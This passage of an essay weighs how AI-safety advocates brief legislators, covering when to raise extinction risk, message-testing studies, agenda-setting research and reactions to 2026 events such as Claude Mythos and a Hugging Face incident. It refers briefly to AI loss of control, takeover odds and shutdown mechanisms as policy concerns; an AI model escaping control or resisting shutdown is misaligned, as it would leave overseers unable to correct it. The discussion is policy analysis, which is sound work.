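The last step is a single request, that legislators require AI developers to show that their systems are safe. García Martínez supports it by pointing out that engineers must show that a bridge will hold and drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. Anyone who disagrees has to argue either that those rules are too strict or that AI is different. Both positions are reasonable, but the second is harder to answer, because engineers know how to test a bridge and nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligent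 system is safe.

Other legislators accept the danger but despair of preventing it. She describes the objection that governments could not even keep videos of suicides off the internet, and answers that this is why they should act before companies release a technology that nobody can withdraw. A specific request also gives these legislators something to do, and the briefer learns more from their response to it than from their thanks.

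### When to mention extinction

ControlAI's method is to bring up extinction in the first meeting, although not in the first sentence. Other advocates think it is better to start with problems that legislators already worry about, such as job losses or chatbots that harm children.

The case for candour is partly about honesty. García Martínez writes that someone who believes humanity could go extinct helps nobody by hiding it. Segerie makes the practical argument that a recommendation is fragile if the people who adopt it don't know the reason for it, because they can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a legislator supports safety tests before release because a briefer talked to her about deepfakes. If a company then offers to label its deepfakes, she has no reason left to insist on the tests.

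The first of two main arguments for starting from familiar harms is that a strange claim can lose an advocate access. Segerie admits that diplomats invite his think tank to meetings partly because it seems serious, and that he feels pressure to seem so. His organisation removed the page about risks from its website, which he now considers a mistake. ControlAI's meetings with British legislators suggest that the danger of losing access is smaller than many advocates feared, but nobody's results include the offices that quietly stop replying.

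The second argument is about power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article, the organiser Alex McCoy says that an argument about extinction will never outweigh the industry's money unless its supporters join forces with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, says advocates should take "side roads" to the subject. The commentator Anton Leicht replies in the same article that a popular movement might drop the issue of extinction, because popular demands are not always good policy.

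Recent events give Leicht some support. According to Segerie, the latest G7 summit prioritized child safety among AI risks, and ministers left loss of control out of their declaration. Officials who start with one AI harm can evidently stop there. But this doesn't show that they would have gone further if they had started with extinction.

Knowing which policy a briefer will ask for settles some of the disagreement about what to tell legislators. Independent testing before release can address dangers to children as well as loss of control, so either is an honest reason to support it. A ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who has heard only about dangers to children, so an advocate of a ban has to explain why it is needed. Segerie, who favours candour, accepts that a first meeting can leave out catastrophic risks if the recommendation doesn't depend on them. He also suggests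 that cautious organisations could invite independent scientists to make the points their own staff won't.

Candor includes admitting uncertainty. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that a speaker who claims to be 99 percent sure of doom will seem arrogant or mad, because listeners won't sit through the assumptions behind the number. It adds that people notice when an expert thinks they are stupid. A briefer who says "I think this is likely, and here is a serious scientist who doesn't" tells the legislator more than one who claims near certainty, and is harder to dismiss.

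### What the Seismic Foundation found

The best-known evidence for starting from familiar harms comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to interest the public in AI's risks. For *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems they cared about, but 60 percent worried about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Seismic concluded that advocates could reach people through these concerns.

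*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes an October 2025 test of 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

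This method measures which messages people prefer, but not how much effect any of them would have. Even if all 18 messages persuaded people to write to their representative, one theme would still come last. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone acted, and in Seismic's focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of this as a political matter. Many believed it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower the theme's score considerably. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, which means people chose its messages as best about as often as worst.

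*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about things unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason is the weakest. It relies on a theory that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs, but about 20 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings for *Many Labs 4* (2022) and found no effect.

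The results also may not apply to legislators. Seismic asked what would move ordinary people to sign a petition, but part of a legislator's job is to think about wars and pandemics, which most voters rarely consider. The study is more useful for predicting which AI issues constituents will write to legislators about.

Advocates may not have to choose between the two kinds of risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction did not reliably make people care less about present harms. Sherman's "side roads" depend on people who begin by worrying about jobs going on to worry about loss of control, which nobody seems to have tested. An advocacy group could test this by randomly choosing whether each briefing opens with jobs or with the 2023 statement, and recording which legislators later raise loss of control themselves.

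### Why one meeting is seldom enough

Segerie thinks a single meeting achieves almost nothing, and cites research on deep canvassing, in which a canvasser talks to a voter for about ten minutes, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories. Segerie puts the effect at about 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread).

That figure matches a 2020 study by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in which canvassers talked to American voters about unauthorised immigrants. The effect lasted at least four months, but it was small. It would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. If 20 percent of voters supported a policy beforehand and opinions followed a bell curve, about 22 percent would support it afterwards. Conversations that used only arguments, without personal stories, had no measurable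 effect.

However, the study is a poor guide to briefings, because it is easier to form an opinion than to reverse one. Most Americans have held views about immigration for years, while many legislators have no view about superintelligence. One in three of the legislators García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign, which would be very surprising if briefings worked like deep canvassing. But a legislator can support the campaign without changing their priorities.

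The better argument for repetition is that legislators forget, and that other issues crowd AI out. Agenda-setting research studies how issues come to seem important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and found that the issues they considered most important closely matched those that the news covered most. The survey couldn't establish whether the news was shaping voters' concerns or following them, but later experiments found that coverage can shape them. When Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited a week of television news to include more stories about a problem, viewers came to see that problem as more important.

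Segerie concludes from this research that an issue needs to come up repeatedly, through different channels and from different people, before it becomes a priority. That is plausible, but the studies were about voters and news, not ministers and meetings, and they don't show how many repetitions are enough. Advertisers have argued about the number since 1972, when the researcher Herbert Krugman suggested that three exposures might be enough.

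He also draws a lesson for people who fund this work. A minister may pay attention to a warning only after she hears it from a second organisation that did not coordinate with the first. That second briefing looks redundant because researchers are rewarded for saying something new. The organisations do have to be independent, since five groups with the same funder and the same slides would give her only one opinion.

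### Will events do the work instead?

Some people think advocacy matters little because AI itself will eventually alarm governments. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", Senator Mark Warner says in AP's September 2026 report *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Congress's record supports him. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, but little came of it.

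Segerie doubts that events are enough, because the ministers' advisers he met after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 were interested in cyberattacks but not in loss of control. When they suspected hype, he told them that Anthropic was good at marketing and had somewhat inflated the model's abilities, but that the underlying trend was real. He concedes that Mythos may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all campaign groups combined.

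He borrows an explanation from Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI. An event changes people's minds only if they already believe that such an event would show AI is dangerous, if they can quickly recognise it, and if it points to an obvious next step. Mythos met these conditions for cyberattacks, since ministers know what a hacker is, but not for loss of control.

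Concern was more widespread among American legislators. In April, the Associated Press reported that many House members openly worried about Mythos at the roundtable where Eli Crane asked about "engineering our own destruction". The Senate was slower to react. Bernie Sanders said on 29 April that senators had held "no serious discussion" of the threat to humanity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

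OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, but serious alarm in Congress began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". LaCasse reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating a safety bill largely because of that resignation. This suggests that legislators needed someone to explain what the hack meant. Congress had also been in recess, which may explain some of the delay.

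Sanders then invited senators from both parties to a private briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. They were unusually well qualified, and the hack was still on people's minds.

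Even so, only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attended on 16 September, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, which cites NBC News. Nobody took minutes, so accounts of the meeting come from those who were there. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, and he wanted a law requiring developers to build shutdown mechanisms into advanced models. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, objected that this could harm innovation. Tegmark was more hopeful, telling Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that concern was finally breaking through in Washington. He was one of the speakers and has campaigned on the issue for years, so he is not a neutral judge of how the meeting went.

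Two weeks later, the president met AI company heads at the White House, and House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The events of 2026 made many legislators aware of loss of control within months, which contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Segerie's account, but did not make them agree on what to do. Advocates probably have most influence just after an event, if they already know the legislator and have a specific proposal ready. Segerie says his own organisation was too slow to use the weeks after Mythos.

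### How outreach could backfire

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues that people who campaign for a goal often help bring about its opposite. One of his examples is AI safety, whose early advocates persuaded people that AGI would be enormously powerful and dangerous but had few useful suggestions about what to do. Some of the people they convinced founded companies to build it, and these companies are now racing each other. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

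The same thing could happen with governments, because a briefing makes two claims: that AI will be extremely powerful, and that nobody knows how to control it. Suppose 80 percent of the legislators who hear a briefing accept the first claim, and 40 percent of those accept the second. Then 32 percent accept both and have a reason to want limits:

0.8 × 0.4 = 32%

The other 48 percent believe only that AI will be powerful, and that belief is a reason to build it before China does. Segerie saw something like this after Mythos, when European officials responded mainly by calling for Europe to have its own AI. A briefer can reduce this danger by first explaining why developers can't fully control AI and then describing how capable it may become, as in the order above.

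Others think Ngo overstates the problem. *Pessimization is just ordinary failure*, which takes its title from his word for achieving the opposite of one's goal, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most of his cases and are more useful to study directly. A commenter on *Richard Ngo's shortform* accepted that public advocacy has risks but said that much of the force of Ngo's argument came from exaggerated framing, and that someone could argue just as strongly in the other direction. Segerie replies that raising awareness did harm when advocates had nothing to ask for, and that they now have many specific proposals. The American government already sees AI as a race, but many of its legislators may not have heard the argument about control.

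Another worry is that laws passed early will fix the wrong rules in place. The European Commission, for example, proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while the bill was still under discussion. Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously, by Segerie's account, but trusts the government so little that he prefers light regulation until the danger is clearer. Segerie answers that if the chance of AI taking over is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a bad law. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could accept the same reasoning and still wait. Legislators who can't settle how likely a takeover is could still pass rules that expire unless renewed, or begin by requiring companies to test for dangers and report them.

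Outreach could also make AI a partisan issue. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites climate change as a warning, since many Americans became more sceptical of human-caused warming even as scientists' agreement grew. AI isn't that polarised. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Democrats generally want stricter rules than Republicans but that both parties are divided. The Republican senator Josh Hawley is investigating OpenAI, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, agrees with Sanders on much of this. Still, a warning from scientists can start to look like a left-wing cause when Sanders is the host and only one Republican senator attends. Republicans might be more willing to hear the same three speakers if Hawley invited them.

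Alarm about AI can also reach people who turn to violence. In April 2026, according to Transformer, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He had written about extinction from AI and posted in PauseAI's online chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of warnings about climate change produced little violence of this kind, and that political campaigns give angry people a nonviolent way to act. The risk of violence is a reason for advocates to choose their words carefully, especially in public, but only a weak reason to avoid private meetings with legislators.

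*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about such effects, questions whether anyone can weigh them precisely enough to say that a given project does more good than harm. If nobody can, the same doubt applies to staying silent, because legislators will then hear about AI from someone else.

Much of what legislators hear about AI comes from AI companies. In June 2026, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, Altman met Johnson, Sanders and the Democratic leaders of both chambers in person to promote OpenAI's plan for regulation. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute aren't neutral either, since both want limits on superintelligence and choose their evidence accordingly. Independent scientists and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have less at stake, but also less time for legislators. A legislator who has to rely on interested parties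 can still hear from several who disagree, ask each which of their claims her staff can check, and put the rest to a sceptic.
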